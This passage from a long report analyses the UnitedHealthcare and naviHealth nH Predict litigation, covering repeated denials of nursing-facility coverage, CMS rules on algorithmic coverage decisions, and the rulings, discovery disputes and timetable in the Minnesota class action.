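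The next denial came on 10 May. Martin appealed and won again. Another followed on 16 May, and this time he didn't appeal because he felt he would only get another denial. He went home on 19 May and died on 23 May. The plaintiffs say the denials led to his death, but the complaint doesn't give a cause of death or any medical opinion connecting the two.

The plaintiffs allege that this is a policy. They say staff request new medical records as soon as a patient wins and are told to issue another denial immediately, so that patients eventually give up, miss a deadline or lose. A former case manager gave STAT a matching account of the records requests. The dates in individual cases also suggest such a policy. Kell's second letter went out a day before KePRO ruled on the first. Perry won on 4 March 2024 and received a new notice on 5 March. Three days later, a UnitedHealth representative told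 his wife that the denial was a mistake and that coverage would run to at least 24 March, but naviHealth insisted that it had ended.

The same pattern appears in a case that predates the lawsuit and isn't part of it. Patricia Maynard, an 80-year-old retired school cafeteria worker in Connecticut, was recovering from a hip replacement when UnitedHealthcare first moved to end her coverage in December 2021. She appealed and won, but got another notice a few days later. This happened ten more times, according to Eric Krupa, a colleague of her lawyer, who was interviewed for KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise*. Medicare's regulator told KFF Health News that repeated appeals were part of the usual process.

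Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee a patient any number of days. The plan must keep paying only until it or the facility decides that the patient no longer needs the care. Acentra Health lists some causes of repeat appeals that aren't the plan's fault, such as nursing homes not recording why a patient still needs daily therapy. It also lists plans going by timelines instead of reviewing the individual patient.

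The timelines seem the more likely explanation. Lipschutz reports that, in Acentra's review, 27% of Medicare Advantage notices were repeats within the same stay, one patient received 12, and many came at regular intervals, such as weekly. Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the plans in 77% of the repeat appeals. If the 27% also holds for appeals, then with 48% of all appeals succeeding, patients won only about 37% of the first ones. Some of that difference is expected because everyone in the repeat group had already shown a real need for care. But if insurers were sending new notices because patients had recovered, they should have won a larger share of the repeat appeals than of the first ones.

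Having to appeal repeatedly can wear down even a patient with a strong case. If a patient had a 77% chance of winning each appeal, and each were independent of the last, the patient would win four in a row only about 35% of the time. The insurer loses little by trying again to end coverage, because if it fails, it pays only for days it already owed. A patient whom Lipschutz calls Mrs. S, an 82-year-old with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg, spent an estimated 20 hours a week on six appeals in about six weeks before she gave up and left. Her plan isn't named, so her case illustrates the burden of the process but isn't evidence about UnitedHealthcare.

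nH Predict's role in the repeated notices, if any, is unknown. The 1% target may have encouraged them, but a weekly schedule would produce the same notices without any forecast.

Since January 2025, a plan that has lost an appeal must state what has changed in the patient's condition before it ends coverage again. Lipschutz takes Acentra's findings as a sign that plans aren't paying enough attention to this rule. That may be true, but eight of the twelve months Acentra reviewed came before the rule took effect.

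## What Medicare's regulator and the court have said

The requirement to explain a repeated notice added to broader rules that CMS issued on 5 April 2023, about three weeks after STAT's first article on nH Predict. CMS had proposed those rules in December 2022, so the article can't have prompted them. The rules apply to coverage from 1 January 2024, and by then families were suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota.

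CMS regulates how a Medicare Advantage plan may decide that a patient no longer qualifies for care. The Minnesota court is considering a separate question, whether UnitedHealthcare kept a written promise about who makes that decision.

### The 2023 rule

CMS explained the rule to insurers in a memo of 6 February 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. A plan must judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes, and must apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. It may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must then publish them free online and support them with widely used treatment guidelines or strong research.

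A predicted length of stay could not meet those conditions as a coverage criterion, because Medicare already has criteria for nursing facility care and naviHealth has published neither the model nor a study of how well it works. UnitedHealth doesn't argue that it could, because it says the forecast isn't a criterion.

The rule also bars a plan from refusing nursing facility care at admission, or sending the patient to a cheaper setting, if a hospital doctor orders the care and the patient meets Medicare's criteria for it. The plan may still offer an alternative, such as therapy at home. Running a model to find the "optimal" placement, as the 2022 presentation notes describe, would therefore be legal if the patient could turn the suggestion down.

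Once a plan approves a course of treatment, the approval must last as long as the care is medically necessary. CMS accepts that a plan can still check during a stay whether the patient qualifies, and stop paying when the patient no longer does. A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review any denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

### Ending care on a predicted length of stay

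CMS wrote in the memo that plans may use algorithms to help with coverage decisions, but that they are responsible for making sure the algorithms comply with every rule on how they make those decisions. An algorithm that determined coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own records would not comply.

CMS gave the example of a decision to end post-acute care. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending the care. The patient must no longer need that level of care when payment stops, which the plan can establish only by "re-assessing the individual patient's condition" before it issues the termination notice. CMS named no company, but the example closely matches what STAT had reported about naviHealth.

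Despite the word "alone", the rest of the passage leaves little room for a plan to count the forecast as even one reason among several. The plan has to keep paying while a patient needs daily skilled care in a facility, whatever the forecast was, and can stop without mentioning the forecast once the patient no longer needs that care. The predicted days, which a medical director cited in Frances Walter's case, would be irrelevant to that test today.

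Some prediction is unavoidable because a plan has to give at least two days' notice before ending coverage. A doctor who reviews the file on Monday must judge whether the patient will still qualify on Wednesday. That judgment is much safer than a forecast made at admission because the doctor has the latest notes.

CMS did not define a re-assessment. It doesn't require the doctor to examine the patient or call the therapists, so reading the records is probably enough. A two-minute look at the file could formally count as a re-assessment, as could a careful half-hour review.

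A larger gap for this dispute is that CMS regulates the grounds for ending care but not the reasons for checking on a patient. naviHealth may therefore use the forecast to choose review dates, as Druga swore it does. CMS did not mention performance targets either. A company could hold its case managers to a 1% limit and still comply with the memo, provided a doctor re-assessed every patient and applied the right test each time. The memo doesn't settle the empirical question of whether doctors can do that reliably when the people preparing their files are under such a limit.

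CMS also said in the memo that in a fast appeal against ending care, the plan has the burden of proving that its decision was correct. naviHealth's training document had put that burden on the nursing home. The memo also told plans to check, before they start using a tool, that it does not create or worsen bias. naviHealth has published no such check of nH Predict.

Most of the Minnesota plaintiffs' disputes date from 2022 and 2023, before the rule applied, although Carol Clemens's and Frank Perry's continued into 2024. The timing matters less than it might, because Medicare's test for a nursing facility stay was the same before the rule. But the rule and memo made it very hard for a plan to defend a denial by pointing to a forecast.

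### Audits, and rules since

CMS planned audits in 2024 of plans that together cover about 88% of Medicare Advantage members. It added narrower audits, on coverage decisions, appeals and compliance, for plans that weren't due a full one. CMS physicians would read files on denied requests and judge whether the plan had followed Medicare's criteria. A plan that failed could receive a warning letter, have to submit a corrective action plan, pay a fine, or face limits on marketing and enrolling new members.

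Audits of this kind can catch wrong denials, but they are badly suited to detecting a forecast's influence. The auditor sees the reason the doctor gave. If a case manager had moved a check to day 15 because of a 16.6-day forecast, the denial letter would not show it. To find out, an auditor would need the patient's nH Predict report and the case manager's performance goals, and CMS did not list either among the things it would examine.

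CMS does not seem to have announced any penalty against UnitedHealthcare over nH Predict. If CMS or another agency has investigated, the plaintiffs may know, because the company has had to give them documents on government investigations of the tool.

There is also little sign that the rule quickly ended weak refusals. Insurers were still reversing nearly all the nursing facility refusals that patients appealed in June 2024.

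In December 2024, CMS proposed a rule for 2026 that would have required plans using AI or other automated systems to do so in a way that gives members equitable access to care. The final rule of April 2025 left that requirement out, although CMS said it might return to the subject. The 2023 rule was not affected. The dropped requirement was about discrimination, so it would probably have changed little about length-of-stay forecasts. In the final rule, CMS did confirm that members can appeal decisions a plan makes while they are receiving care.

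A separate CMS rule on prior authorization took effect in January 2026. Plans now have seven days instead of 14 to decide a standard request, must give a specific reason when they refuse, and must publish yearly approval and refusal rates. Those rates combine all medical services and leave out stays that a plan cut short, so they won't show what naviHealth does. CMS's proposed rule for 2027 would drop a yearly study of whether prior authorization falls more heavily on disabled and low-income members.

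### The claims that survived

No court has ruled on whether nH Predict made any denial. The rulings so far in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* cover which claims can go ahead, which documents the company must hand over, and the deadlines in the case.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), dated 13 February, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims and let the other two proceed. He had to address two legal obstacles, either of which could have ended the case.

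Medicare law normally requires patients to finish the appeals process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge Tunheim waived the requirement for two reasons. Patients who have to pay for care or go without it while they appeal can suffer harm that later payment won't repair. The plaintiffs had also alleged that the company made it impossible to finish the process, by issuing new denials to patients who won appeals and by paying the few claims that got close to the end.

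Tunheim assumed that these allegations were true, as a judge must when deciding whether a complaint can proceed, so they are not findings. He noted that appeals courts disagree on whether a waiver also requires the plaintiffs' claims to be separate from the claim for benefits, a condition these plaintiffs did not meet. UnitedHealth Group still denies that the court has jurisdiction. If an appeals court eventually agreed, the case could end without anyone deciding what the tool did.

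The other obstacle was preemption, the principle that federal law displaces state law. In 2003 Congress made Medicare's standards for private plans override any state law about those plans, except laws on licensing and solvency. Under the test that binds the Minnesota court, a state-law claim fails if it would regulate the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrate that standard's purpose.

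Tunheim dismissed the claim of insurance bad faith. He reasoned that deciding it would require the court to judge whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable, when Medicare's rules already cover how plans make coverage decisions. He also dismissed the claim of unjust enrichment and those based on Oregon, Minnesota and California law.

The two surviving claims are that the company broke the terms of the contract and that it violated an implied duty of good faith, which forbids one side from depriving the other of what the contract promised. UnitedHealthcare's evidence of coverage told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions on the care they receive, and it did not mention artificial intelligence. Tunheim concluded that the court could compare the company's conduct with that document without setting any standard for Medicare.

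Tunheim wrote in the opinion that the company "denies any use of nH Predict", citing a footnote in a July 2024 brief. In later filings, the company denies only that it uses the tool to decide coverage, and its witness has sworn that case managers use it.

### Why it matters who decides

The question left for the court is whether people made the coverage decisions, as the company promised, or whether the tool made them in practice. Preemption removed most questions about the quality of the forecast from the case, so the court won't decide whether nH Predict is accurate or whether a sensible insurer would use it. It probably won't decide whether each patient needed more days either, except perhaps to calculate damages.

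UnitedHealth responded to the ruling by calling the allegations unfounded and saying that medical directors make the coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

Whether a denial breaks Medicare's rules and whether it breaches the contract are separate questions, and the answers can differ for the same patient. If a doctor reads a patient's file closely, ignores the forecast and wrongly concludes that she can manage at home, the denial breaks Medicare's rules. But a physician made the decision, so UnitedHealth seems to have kept the promise at issue in the Minnesota case.

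In the clearest cases, UnitedHealth should win on the contract claim if doctors never saw the forecast or ignored it. It should lose if they signed whatever the forecast implied, because they would have decided very little themselves. Cigna, another large insurer, faces a similar accusation over different software. According to Potter's description of that complaint, Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second.

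The evidence about naviHealth points more toward a middle case, in which a person decides but the forecast affects when the case comes up, how the file reads or how hard anyone argues for more days. A doctor who considers a forecast still makes a decision in the ordinary sense. The plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that a decision may not be the doctor's even if the doctor thought about it. The wording of the promise gives them only modest help, because it doesn't exclude tools and it refers to clinical staff as well as physicians, so even a denial by a nurse would arguably keep it.

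The good-faith claim might have let the plaintiffs argue beyond the contract's text. A company that promises decisions by clinicians and then disciplines them for deciding against a forecast has arguably made the promise worthless without breaking its literal terms. But when Tunheim refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider his ruling, he clarified that the contract claims are "limited to breaches of EOC terms", meaning terms of the evidence of coverage. It is now uncertain how far the good-faith claim can reach beyond those terms.

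### The request to try the main question first

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery, the stage when each side must give the other its evidence, into two parts. The first would cover only whether UnitedHealth had used nH Predict in place of medical directors to deny nursing facility coverage to the named plaintiffs, which it called a "threshold factual question." UnitedHealth would then ask for judgment, and discovery about other members would follow only if the plaintiffs' claims survived.

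This approach had some merit because it would have addressed the central question first and might have produced an answer years sooner. If doctors had clearly decided the named plaintiffs' cases without the forecast, the company would have avoided handing over many records.

On 8 September 2025, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused UnitedHealth's request to split discovery into stages. Her reasons were mainly practical. If UnitedHealth lost its early motion, the parties would have to go through discovery and judgment twice. The same documents often bear on both the eight plaintiffs and the wider class, so the lawyers would keep arguing about which stage a document belonged to. She also noted that the company had resisted discovery several times and had proposed the split only after losing part of its motion to dismiss.

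Her decision also affects what the evidence can show, though she didn't give this as a reason for it. The files of eight patients could show whether a doctor cited a forecast, but not whether managers pressed staff to meet a target or whether patients with shorter forecasts tended to lose coverage sooner, which takes hundreds of cases to establish. Two of the eight were refused admission when, according to the company, reviewers had stopped running forecasts for such requests, so a first stage limited to the plaintiffs would have left at most six useful files.

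### The documents ordered in March 2026

The parties soon disagreed again about how much the company had to produce. On 9 March 2026, Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave each side part of what it wanted.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How it works, its design goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, who developed it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
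| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on handling post-acute claims and on projected savings | The companies' value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Performance and discipline records of case managers and medical directors from November 2017 | Discipline records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | |
| Investigations | Government investigations of nH Predict or other AI used on post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other AI tools |
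| Policies and training | Nursing facilities, from January 2017 | Rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals |

The savings documents could be especially useful. UnitedHealth would have difficulty maintaining that the forecast was only for planning if the people who valued naviHealth expected savings from ending stays at or near the predicted day, but the documents would support the company if those savings were expected to come from fewer readmissions or from arranging home care sooner.

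UnitedHealth did not want to produce records from before 1 July 2019, when it says naviHealth began working for its members. Elkins disagreed because the plaintiffs need earlier records to see whether training, incentives and denials changed. In explaining why, she wrote that a Senate report had confirmed that the company's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

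That remark was about whether documents were relevant, and it only weakly supports the plaintiffs' case. The doubled rate combines nursing facilities with the two kinds of hospital, and in the same order Elkins accepted that naviHealth does not use nH Predict in those hospitals.

She also ordered the company to name the doctors and case managers involved in notices of non-coverage for 300 members of the proposed class, and to provide their phone numbers and last known addresses. The people who spoke to STAT had mostly chosen to respond to a critical article, so these names would give the plaintiffs' lawyers a much less self-selected group of witnesses, particularly among former employees. How representative the group is will depend on how the 300 members are chosen.

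UnitedHealth asked for more time, and the plaintiffs didn't object. The *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) set deadlines of 6 May for the names and the documents on government investigations, and 20 May for the discipline records. The plaintiffs' lawyers should therefore have had most of this material since the spring, but little of it is public.

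### The dispute over overpayment

Since then the parties have argued mainly about money. One of the plaintiffs' theories is that members paid for reviews by clinicians but received something worth less, so all of them overpaid. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), their lawyers call the difference a "price premium". If the court accepts this theory, it could compensate members who never entered a nursing facility, and the plaintiffs would not have to prove that each denial was wrong.

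The theory has an obvious difficulty, which UnitedHealth Group raised in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), in that many members pay no premium. The government pays much of the price of a Medicare Advantage plan. Each year an insurer submits a bid to CMS with its expected costs per member, and CMS reviews the figures and approves or rejects them. In March 2026 the plaintiffs asked for all of UnitedHealth's bids since 2017, along with the data behind the bids' estimates for post-acute care.

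UnitedHealth says the plaintiffs have introduced a new theory, that it misled CMS in its bids and so obtained rates that were too high. It responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which bars ordinary lawsuits that challenge rates a regulator has approved. The deadline for adding defenses had passed more than a year earlier. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known about the overpayment theory since the first complaint in 2023 and had waited three months after identifying the defense to raise it.

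Elkins allowed the new defense on 1 September 2026, after a hearing. The ruling only lets UnitedHealth argue the defense. The company filed its revised answer three days later.

The question about the tool still matters to the argument over rates, because members didn't overpay for review by clinicians if clinicians did the reviewing. The bids could also matter to that question, because an insurer that expects shorter nursing facility stays has to reflect them in its projected costs. The bids and their supporting data may therefore show how many days the company expected to pay for after hiring naviHealth. When UnitedHealth responded to the request in April, it did not agree to produce any of the bids or data.

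### What happens next

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), dated 21 May, set most of the current timetable.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' expert reports on class certification | 14 September 2026, later moved to 14 October |
| UnitedHealth's expert reports on class certification | 10 December 2026 |
| Plaintiffs' motion for class certification | 31 December 2026 |
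| UnitedHealth's opposition | 4 March 2027 |
| End of fact discovery | 11 March 2027 |
| Motions to decide claims without a trial | 29 July 2027 |
| Case ready for trial | About 6 December 2027 |

Elkins moved the first date at the September hearing, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), and told the parties to propose changes to the others by 14 September, so the later dates may have moved too. They had already been pushed back once. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) required the plaintiffs to disclose their trial experts by 11 December 2026, three months earlier than the May timetable did.

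The court has not certified a class, which would let the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and UnitedHealth opposes certification. The decision will probably come closer to the question of what nH Predict does than any ruling so far. The members' cases have a good deal in common if naviHealth applied the forecast to everyone in much the same way, but they may differ too much for one trial if doctors judged each patient individually. UnitedHealth may well rely on a 2011 Supreme Court decision that female Walmart employees could not sue as one nationwide class over pay and promotion because local managers had made those decisions at their own discretion.

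A ruling on class certification would not settle whether the tool made denials. The named plaintiffs could still pursue their own claims if the court refused to certify a class, and certification would show only that the question can be answered for many people at once.

The most informative evidence may come from depositions, in which witnesses answer the other side's questions under oath. UnitedHealth said that none had taken place by 10 August 2026. The May timetable gave the parties until 28 September to request testimony from a representative who speaks for the company. That representative could be asked about matters that Druga and Vogler left out of their declarations, including whether medical directors could see the predicted stay when they reviewed a case.

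Most of the patients will be unable to testify. William Hull's executors took over his claim after *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), filed in July. Of the two surviving plaintiffs, only Glennette Kell was in a nursing facility when coverage ended.

An answer may come from Kentucky before Minnesota. Humana members are suing the insurer there, and the *Memorandum Opinion & Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let part of their case go ahead. Humana also used naviHealth, so testimony about how reviewers treated the forecast could be relevant to UnitedHealthcare's members, although the two insurers may have given naviHealth different instructions.
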